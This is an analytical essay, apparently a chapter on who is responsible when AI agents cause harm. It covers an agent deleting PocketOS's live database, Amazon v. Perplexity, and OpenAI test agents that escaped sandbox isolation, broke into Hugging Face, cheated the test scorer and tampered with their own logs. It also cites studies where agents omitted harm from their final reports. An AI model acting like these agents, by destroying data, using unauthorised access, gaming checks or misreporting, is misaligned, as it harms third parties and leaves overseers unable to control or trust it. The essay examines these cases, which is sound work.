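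Cursor supplied the software that ran the agent's commands and some of the agent's rules. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop actions that might "alter or destroy production environments". He argues that Cursor knew its safeguards could fail, because one of its staff had admitted to "a critical bug" in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite instructions to stop. That bug was in a planning mode, and Crane doesn't say that PocketOS was using that mode. Still, Cursor could have required approval for any command that sends a password to an outside service. Blocking only the dangerous commands would have been harder, because the agent used a general command for sending web requests. Only the address and the word "volumeDelete" in the request showed what it would do.

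Anthropic trained the model and had some warning from its own tests. In February 2026, it reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", but judged that this didn't affect the model's release. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another Anthropic report that mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. According to The American Bazaar, the model had once used a GitHub access token that wasn't its own. So Anthropic could foresee this kind of act, though it knew nothing about PocketOS. It could have trained the model to be more cautious, but it couldn't control what Crane's token allowed. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor.

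Railway could have prevented the loss most easily. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Railway had therefore already recognised that people delete things by mistake and built a remedy, which it extended to the API within days of the incident. It also knew that AI agents were using its platform. The day before the deletion, it had promoted a service for connecting them to it, though the PocketOS agent didn't use that service.

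In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and "decided to call a legacy endpoint", an older route into Railway's system. Cooper was right that the AI chose the deletion, but Railway had left the older route without a delay on deletions. The AI Incident Database lists Crane and PocketOS as deployers, and Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers. It lists Railway's API only as an "implicated system", although Railway was best placed to prevent the loss.

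*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) describes the failure as layered, because the agent could reach a powerful token and Railway's design exposed the live data and the backups to the same deletion. A token that couldn't delete volumes, an approval request that someone actually read or a 48-hour delay could each have prevented the loss. So several companies share causal responsibility, though none chose the deletion. That doesn't imply a responsibility gap, because, as Königs argued, such gaps can arise only when nobody was careless. Railway was careless to leave a known safeguard off the route that programs use, and PocketOS was careless too if it relied on backups without checking where they were.

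### The confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and posted its reply. The agent quoted the rule against guessing and said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. It then wrote "I violated every principle I was given" and listed its failures. Crane described the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

Some of the agent's reply can be checked. The command shows what the agent did, and Crane says the rules it quoted are consistent with Cursor's documentation and PocketOS's own rules. The agent's claim that it had assumed the deletion would stay within staging needs other evidence, because the command doesn't show why the agent sent it.

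The model wrote its explanation after the deletion, from a text that included its rules, its earlier commands and Crane's question. It could have produced a plausible explanation from that text alone, whether or not it was true. The question also invited an apology, and Live Science notes that AI agents can be sycophantic.

People can usually answer Anscombe's question "Why are you doing that?" without looking up what they did, but the agent may have explained its actions much as a stranger would, by reading a record of the session. We could test this by giving that record to a different model and asking it to answer as the agent. If it wrote much the same confession, we would learn little from the original that we couldn't learn from the record.

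Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents as simulations and ran current models in them (*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 2026). They call an agent's account of its own actions "a weak source". Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. The figures show that agents' accounts need checking, but not that agents confess too readily, since these agents reported too little.

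Another of their results bears more directly on the confession. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the agent had already received information that revealed the danger, such as a list of empty placeholder files. Yet it did not mention the danger before acting in any of the 164. So an agent that clearly explains a danger afterwards may not have considered it before acting.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of a harmful step by going back to the moment before it, changing one thing and having the model choose again several times. For PocketOS, one could add a note saying that the volume held live data. If the agent then usually didn't delete the volume, that would support its claim that it hadn't known. This test requires a full record of the session. Without one, even the order of events is uncertain. In Crane's account, the agent decided to delete a volume and then looked for a token,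 whereas in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, the agent came across the token while searching for a way forward.

Readers understandably took the reply as an admission, because it was detailed, unflattering and in the first person. We tend to believe people who admit to something that could get them fired, but the agent faced no such risk. The reply also helped Crane's case against Cursor, because it seemed to show that the rules were in place and had failed. Jacobs wrote that the model's account "made clear" that it had skipped basic checks. Even Live Science, which warned against reading too much into the reply, used "then confesses" in its headline. The news item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* was more careful, and recommended "a grain of salt" because some of the details came from the chatbot. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić,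 2026) similarly reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and then apologised.

Treating the reply as an admission that the agent ignored its rules can also lead to the wrong remedy, which is to state the rules more forcefully. PocketOS's rule against guessing was already in capitals and contained a swear word. Wang and colleagues tested several remedies on the simulations in which each model had most often caused harm. With no remedy, the models caused harm in 85 to 98 per cent of sessions, and repeating the rule in the user's message reduced this only to between 67 and 80 per cent. A note naming the danger and its consequence, added each time the agent received a result from its software, worked better. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, though the rate for some other models was as high as 62 per cent.

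Such a note works only if someone has already noticed the danger, and nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do. Wang and colleagues also advise keeping passwords for live systems where agents can't reach them, which would have protected the database whatever the agent's reasons were.

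## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether the user or the software visits the shop

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent that can shop for people. Amazon wants to know whether a person or an agent is using its shop, and to keep some agents out, whereas Railway's software would have deleted PocketOS's database for anyone or anything with a valid token. The case has depended on who visits Amazon when a customer asks for something and software does the clicking.

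### How the Assistant shops

Comet runs on the user's own computer and works like other browsers until she turns on a feature called the Assistant. Suppose she asks it to find a cheap kettle on Amazon. The process, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor summarises it from the appeal court's opinion, goes roughly like this:

1. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
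2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it, with her instructions, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a certain kettle.
4. The Assistant clicks, and her browser requests the next page from Amazon.

This is much like the loop in the Rome app, but it runs in two places. Perplexity's servers work out each step, and the user's computer carries it out, so Amazon receives requests only from her computer. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, Amazon's expert conceded in court that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity". If the user is logged in, the Assistant can reach pages that need her password, such as the checkout.

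Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the shop. Browsers usually identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter of 31 October, told Perplexity to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". Amazon also tried technical blocks, but they didn't keep Comet out.

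Amazon and Perplexity disagree about why Amazon objects to Perplexity's shopping agent, but the reason doesn't determine whether the user or the software visits the shop. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and an agent looking for a kettle can ignore the sponsored ones. Perplexity told the court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Amazon denied that advertising was its concern and said it feared a "degraded shopping experience", FindLaw reports.

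### A law against breaking into computers

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law of 1986 against hacking. Prosecutors can use it, and so can companies that suffer losses. To win, Amazon has to show five things, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists:

| What Amazon has to show | How it applies here |
|---|---|
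| Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer | The main dispute, because Perplexity says its users did this |
| It had no authorization, or went beyond what it had | Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out, but the users had let the Assistant in |
| It obtained information by doing so | The Assistant reads customers' account pages |
| The information came from a "protected computer" | In practice, this covers almost any computer connected to the internet |
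| This caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year | Amazon says it had to build new systems to detect Comet's traffic |

Courts have generally interpreted the Act narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer exceed their authorization if they take information from areas that are off limits to them, but not if they misuse information they are allowed to see.

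### Two courts, two visitors

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from Amazon while the case was going on. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

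Chesney's ruling extended a principle from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the principle as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if its users have consented to it. Similarly, a warehouse club can turn away someone who has borrowed a member's card.

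At the hearing on 11 June, the appeal judges seemed doubtful about Perplexity's case too. They resisted the company's comparison between asking the Assistant for something and searching in an ordinary browser, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

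On 4 August, the three judges unanimously threw out the injunction. They considered three possible visitors and ruled out two of them:

- **Perplexity.** To access a computer is to enter it, and Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not enough by itself.
- **The Assistant.** The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation such as a company. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage that McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes.
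- **The user.** She accesses Amazon, and the Assistant helps her do particular things there.

The judges noted that the earlier decision in *Power Ventures* was mainly about authorization, and that the court there had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers. They found the Assistant closer to a browser extension in another case, which collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but in neither case do the developer's servers contact the website directly.

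The judges also relied on the rule that courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused, because they worried that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of customers who let the Assistant in. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since it included the complaint that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. Amazon's claim under California's anti-hacking law failed for the same reason as the federal one, because liability under that law also depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

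### Whose tool it is

Calling the Assistant a tool rules it out as the visitor but leaves open who is using it. Perplexity is a company, so under the Act it could be the one using the tool to enter. The court rejected that conclusion largely because the user directs the task and the traffic passes through her device.

The second fact can't be enough on its own. Suppose a hacker takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to read a bank's files. The bank receives requests only from the laptop, but the hacker is plainly the one who broke in. The kettle case is different because the user asked for the visit, so her direction must matter a good deal in deciding who visited the shop.

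Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity's servers are not passive, because they work out each step the user left open. The user asked for a cheap kettle on Amazon, but she didn't decide what to type, which results to open or when to go to the checkout. On this view, Perplexity is more like a personal shopper than a browser maker. Under *Power Ventures*, a shop can refuse to admit a personal shopper even if the customer insists.

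Perplexity replied that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The digital rights group EFF agrees, because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Similarly, a driver using a navigation app is the one who goes to the airport, even though the app's servers may choose every turn. But the driver steers the car, while the Assistant's user may be doing something else as it runs.

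The reply is convincing about the visit but less so about the steps the user left open. She named the shop, used her own account and computer, and could have closed the window at any time. We can say she went to Amazon to look for a kettle without saying she chose the third result. The Act concerns only the visit, so the judges didn't need to decide who made the other choices.

The judges also didn't need to decide whether the Assistant can act. By "tool" they meant something that is not a legal person, and a guard dog can act without being one. The ruling is therefore compatible with the view that the Assistant chose the third result, in the same modest sense that the mouse on the ice chose a side.

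### Changing the facts

The court's two facts point to the same person in the kettle case, but they can come apart. The Ninth Circuit has ruled only on facts like those in the first row of this table:

| Request | What the user directed | Which computer contacts Amazon | Who accesses Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find me a cheap kettle on Amazon" | The visit and its purpose | Hers | The user |
| "Get my nephew a birthday present" | The purpose, but no particular shop | Hers | Probably the user, but perhaps not intentionally |
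| "Compare kettles on Amazon", after which the Assistant buys one | The visit, but not the purchase | Hers | Probably the user |
| "Watch kettle prices on Amazon overnight", with the Assistant running on Perplexity's servers | The visit and its purpose | Perplexity's | Uncertain, possibly Perplexity |

In the birthday case, the user may not know that the Assistant will try Amazon. If she doesn't mind where the present comes from, we could say that she intends whatever visits are needed, just as Davidson said that someone raising an arm intends whatever muscle movements that takes. But that would be hard to say if she had boycotted Amazon for years. Perplexity argued that any intent to enter protected pages belongs to the user because the Assistant acts at her direction, but this argument gets weaker as she directs less. If Perplexity didn't access Amazon and she didn't intend to, the Act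 might apply to neither of them. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when nobody intended the access, as when models being tested intruded into Hugging Face.

Even if the Assistant buys a kettle the user didn't want, she still directed the visit, and her browser still requested every page. She never directed the Assistant to the checkout, which needs her password, but the account is her own. She also isn't to blame for what happened on a page just because she accessed it. Whether she has to pay depends on the contract rules for electronic agents, not on a hacking law. She might find it hard to prove that she asked only for a comparison because, as HaystackID points out, the records of what an agent did may be divided between the user's device, her account and the AI provider's systems.

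The overnight case is the hardest test of the ruling. The user wants the same kettle and makes as many of the decisions as before, but Amazon now receives requests from Perplexity's computers. Ropes & Gray and Cooley both warn AI companies that this arrangement is riskier. If this arrangement made Perplexity the visitor, the answer would depend on where the software runs rather than on who made the decisions. That is a sensible way to apply a law about entering computers, but a poor way to decide who is responsible for the purchase.

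The answer might not change. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, which recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By the same reasoning, the user who asked for the price watch might still be the one visiting Amazon. But Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against RMG, a company that supplied software to ticket brokers. As he understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves, and RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses.

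### What Amazon can still do

The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify an injunction, so a fuller record could still change the outcome. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The law firm ZwillGen notes that they also left open whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer would be the one accessing the website.

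Amazon could also argue that Perplexity broke a contract, competed unfairly or interfered with Amazon's servers (trespass to chattels). Such claims can succeed where a claim under the hacking law fails, as happened in an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ did not access the profiles without authorization, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

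The judges said in a footnote that Amazon can also enforce its terms of service against its own customers, which is awkward because the ruling was meant partly to protect them. If the user is the visitor, she may also have broken a promise not to use an agent. Goldman asks whether Amazon could even sue users under the hacking law. *Van Buren* would make that difficult, since a customer who uses the Assistant to read her own order history is looking at pages she is allowed to see. A contract claim would be easier to make, though suing customers over small purchases would be bad for business.

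On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Amazon argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, and the case returned to the district court. It was still there in late November, according to Everything-PR (2026).

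*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed a new version of its complaint there on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if the statement was about how the Assistant reaches Amazon, because the August ruling depends on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's.

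Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to the shop saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. The message described the agent as the visitor but relied on the customer's agreement.

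## The intrusion into Hugging Face by models under test

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Perplexity's users had wanted something from Amazon, but nobody appears to have asked OpenAI's models to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had built the models, run them and set their tasks, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user at once.

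### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the test prompts models "to pursue advanced exploitation", and that it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most they could do. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's longer account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then entered Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

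OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, each working on a task from the test. About 1,200 of them joined a message board that agents had improvised, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. Chris Painter gave these figures to a Senate subcommittee, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the incident with Redwood Research.

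The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until 20 July.

### An order to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face

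In August OpenAI called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and wrote that "no human directed" them. At an event on 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, criticised such human-like descriptions of AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, we don't ask "what do we do about the tool?" He added that "audit trails tell the real story", as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*.

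Ferguson is right that OpenAI told the models to hack, but the target it gave them was a piece of software inside the test. Just before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, one agent wrote in its chain of thought (the text a model produces while working through a task) that "the system/user asks exploit target, not external HF". This is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, because the agent wrote it before acting and it gave a reason not to do what the agent then did. OpenAI could settle most of the matter by publishing the exact prompt. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left the prompt out and that the company didn't answer her question about it.

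METR and Redwood Research found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems in the intended way, and they were concerned that the scorer would detect this. OpenAI later found that its version of the scorer didn't check for it, so the attack gained the agents nothing. OpenAI's July statement had said that the models were looking for the test's solutions. On that account, the attack would have been a means of completing the test, much as deleting records is one way of cleaning them up.

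The agents were therefore pursuing a passing score, which is not quite the goal OpenAI had given them. They may have learned to do this in training. OpenAI reports that attempts at this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training reinforced these attempts. If so, OpenAI partly trained the behaviour into the model without asking for it.

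Audit trails are less help here than Ferguson suggests. Zweifel-Keegan thinks companies will need records of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and which limits they enforced. For this test, such records would show limits that the agents exceeded. But records are weak evidence if the software they describe can edit them, and the agents ran what METR and Redwood Research described to Forlini as "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions".

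Ferguson's main conclusion still holds. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), he said that businesses using AI agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. This applies whether or not the agents followed orders, just as the owner of a guard dog can be to blame for a bite even if she had told the dog to sit. And to call a model misaligned is to say that its maker didn't get it to behave as intended.

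### Which of the agents acted

The agents that entered Hugging Face chose to do so, by the modest standard that the mouse on the ice meets. They met an obstacle, looked for ways around it and changed their plans when something failed. But another agent saw on the message board that others were breaking in, called it "clearly unethical" and said it wouldn't do the same.

Some agents refused, so "the model did it" is too crude a description. OpenAI says one internal research model drove the intrusion, but it doesn't say which model those agents ran on. If it was the same one, the same trained weights produced both the agents that attacked and the agents that refused, and we would need something like Chalmers's threads to distinguish them.

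The agent that had noted the limits of its task paused. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, writing that "GO authorization" had arrived. The other agent had no authority to approve anything. So the first agent responded to a reason, but it was a bad one, and a sensible employee would have checked with somebody at the company.

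The agents also came closer to acting together, in Bratman's sense, than a car and its passenger do. When one asked the others to pause while it prepared a step, some wrote that they would wait for its signal. But they coordinated poorly. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work.

No human was part of these plans. Nyholm holds people responsible for machines that they supervise, and he accepts that there could be a real gap in responsibility if they completely lost control. OpenAI fits neither case. It had the authority to stop the test, but it wasn't watching until 19 July, when it began to stop the test after a security alert. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, cite a count of about 17,000 actions in under two days. That is far too many for a person to approve one by one, though software could have monitored them.

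### A break-in without an intruder

In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit could treat the user as the visitor under the federal hacking law because she had asked for the visit and her own computer made it. In the Hugging Face case, the activity started on OpenAI's computers, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked for it. If the agents were OpenAI's tools, the access was OpenAI's, but the law punishes only intentional access. Even if the agents had something like an intention of their own, nobody could charge them, because they aren't legal persons. As Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

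At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout one of the long reports on the incident, as a thought experiment. He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

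Comparing the AI agent to an employee shows how serious the conduct was, but it also introduces an intention that the law does not recognise in an AI agent. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have intended to, and American courts can hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*. With an AI agent, there is no legally recognised intention to pass on to the company. Ohm himself told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for humans, could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

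The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations by how much the user asked for. They resemble the versions of Henry Brown's story in which he orders the hack or only asks for money:

| Situation | Where a court could find intent | How the Hugging Face case compares |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the agent to hack someone | In the instruction | OpenAI told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face |
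| The user gives a broad instruction, and the agent hacks someone to carry it out | In what the user could foresee, or avoided finding out | OpenAI was testing the models because they might be good at hacking |
| The agent does something that nobody expected or authorised | Perhaps nowhere | OpenAI didn't direct the intrusion, but it had seen warning signs |

The case is closest to the last row. Alston & Bird's example for that row is a security agent that has permission to look for weaknesses in one environment and breaks into someone else's. But they add that ignored warnings could change the analysis, and OpenAI had at least one warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about the board or understand what the messages meant.

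Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company this happened to can say it didn't know. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. By Kajunju's reasoning, any company whose agents do this again has at least acted knowingly. But prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made this particular access unauthorised. A company that runs its agents knowing only that they sometimes enter other organisations' systems has taken a risk, which is a different kind of fault from acting knowingly.

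Courts also treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding it out. OpenAI wasn't running its usual monitors on this test, but nothing it has published suggests that it left them off to stay ignorant. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he wouldn't rely on the current hacking law for a charge.

Cohen and colleagues think there may be a way around the problem, because part of the law covers people who recklessly cause damage. They argue that testing a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could be reckless. However, the provision they quote applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result, so recklessness isn't enough when the intent to access the computer is missing.

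Their precedents have the same limitation, because the defendants intended the step that led to the harm, whereas OpenAI didn't mean its agents to reach Hugging Face at all. Robert Morris was convicted over a program that copied itself across a computer network and did damage without further direction from him, but he had written it to spread to other people's machines. Porsche faced a claim over a software update that accidentally damaged a car's systems, but it had meant to send the update.

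A court may have to address the question anyway. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, Liu reports. The group is not asking for money but for an order keeping OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### Careless instead of criminal

To win a negligence suit, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm, but not that anyone intended the intrusion. Ohm told the senators that ordinary negligence and product-liability law might already apply to incidents like this one, as might the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

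OpenAI was arguably careless. It had a reason to turn off the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, since a model that refuses can't show how well it hacks. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, because a monitor that only alerts staff needn't interfere with the test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it has also used the incident to improve its monitoring for this sort of behaviour, so the monitors it had in July might not have done as well. What the team saw in May is stronger evidence because they saw it without the benefit of hindsight.

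Negligence works less well if the company was careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure when running with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. If the number of participants had fallen by a factor of 100, there would still have been about seven, and it took only one to find the passwords that the others used. This estimate is rough, because agents that joined in also encouraged others. But a company could take that precaution, meet any reasonable standard and still have an agent break into a hospital, which would then have to bear the loss.

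Köhler would call such a case an accident for which nobody is to blame, but that leaves open who should pay for the harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful. Ohm urged Congress to impose strict liability on AI companies when their agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. As Liu reports it, the proposal probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, whose losses were of other kinds.

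Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue under the federal hacking law when an agent carries out an attack (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Victims can already sue under that law, so the change would achieve little unless Congress also dealt with the lack of intent. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley said it would cover reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness would be easier to prove than intent, but victims of a careful company's agent would still receive no compensation.

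### Looking for fault in the system

Mukherjee and Chang propose a different way to deal with missing intent. They want courts to examine how the AI system itself works, and to use what they find as evidence about the people behind it. They call this framework Operational Agency. It looks at three features, each of which stands in for something courts normally look for in a person:

| Feature of the system | What it stands in for | What a court might consider in the Hugging Face case |
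|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The agents kept working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | An agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky" |
| Safety architecture | The care taken | OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and wasn't running its monitors |

A court would then draw a graph of how the developer, the deployer, the user and any AI systems influenced each other, and use it to divide the fault among the humans and companies. The AI would not become a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to Roman law, under which a slave could do business using a fund his master had given him. The master was fully liable if he had ordered the deal, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund.

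Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates several other AIs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was innocent, no AI can be sued, and the developer can say that it made a general-purpose product. They want to prevent the system's independence from protecting everyone involved.

But intent doesn't transfer in this way. If an agent worked hard to get into Hugging Face, that shows what the agent was aiming at, but not that anyone at OpenAI had the same aim. The agents tried to hide what they were doing, which suggests that nobody there did. The law sometimes holds people responsible for crimes they commit through someone innocent, such as a poisoner who gets an unsuspecting nurse to deliver the dose. But the poisoner meant to kill, and nobody at OpenAI had an equivalent intention for the agents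 to carry out.

Goals are also harder to observe than the framework requires. In July, OpenAI thought the agents' goal was to get the test's answers. A month later, METR and Redwood Research concluded that it was mainly to fool the scorer. Both explanations fit many of the same actions. Orseau and colleagues found the same problem with their triangle, which counted as an agent or a device depending on which goals they allowed.

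Mukherjee and Chang can reply that their framework is meant to look past the system to the human choices behind it. This is a good reply for safety architecture, because OpenAI decided which safeguards to use. It also holds to some extent for goal-directedness, if training rewarded the agents for cheating. But those choices suggest that OpenAI may have been careless, not that it intended a break-in. The framework could therefore be useful in a negligence case, but it would be unfair in a criminal case if it treated a system's goal as its maker's goal.

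### Running the attack again

Another way to find out why a system did something is to change one fact and let the model choose again, as Wang and colleagues did in their replays. Such replays could help explain the three intrusions by Anthropic's models. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic had told those models that they had no internet access, so the models may have mistaken real systems for part of the test.

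In an invented example, investigators run such a test 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a note that the target belongs to a real company unconnected to the test. The model attacks in 60 of the 100 runs either way. When the investigators ask it separately about such an attack, it answers that attacking would be harmful.

If the model had attacked because it thought the target was part of a simulation, the note should have made it attack less often, just as the mouse changes direction when the ice becomes more slippery. So this result would count against the most charitable explanation, that the model didn't know the target was real.

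But replays work only if the model treats what it is told as true. Tests can contain false statements, and the model might treat "this is a real company" as one of them. A lower attack rate wouldn't by itself show whether the model was avoiding harm to a real company or behaving better because the note made it seem likely that someone was watching. The investigators could learn more by separating the replays in which the model's chain of thought treats the company as real from those in which it doesn't.

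The model's answer to the separate question would also have two possible interpretations. The model may have considered the harm during the attack and gone ahead anyway, or it may have been busy with the task and never thought about the harm. We would call a person callous in the first case and thoughtless in the second, and we usually blame callousness more. Some of the Hugging Face agents did question the attack. One wrote that it was arguably unauthorised, then added "Yet goal solution". If its chain of thought reflects what led to its actions, that agent noticed the objection and gave it too little weight.

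Even a perfect replay would show what a model tends to do, not why it acted as it did in one particular run. A model might attack equally often whether or not it knows that the target is real, yet the thought that the target was fake might still have been decisive in the original run.

OpenAI's comparison with ChatGPT's software has a similar weakness. OpenAI changed the software and the standing instructions together, so we can't tell which of them the model was responding to. We learn more from the comparison about OpenAI, which had chosen the riskier arrangement for its test, than about the model. We don't need to know what the agents were thinking to decide whether that choice was careless, but we do need to know what difference it made and whether OpenAI could have foreseen that difference.

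## Chatbot promises, search summaries and the defence that the AI did it

To win a negligence suit, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless. Jake Moffatt had to show the same about Air Canada in a much smaller case, which began when he asked the chatbot on the airline's website a question.

Moffatt was booking a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the application. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the page about bereavement travel.

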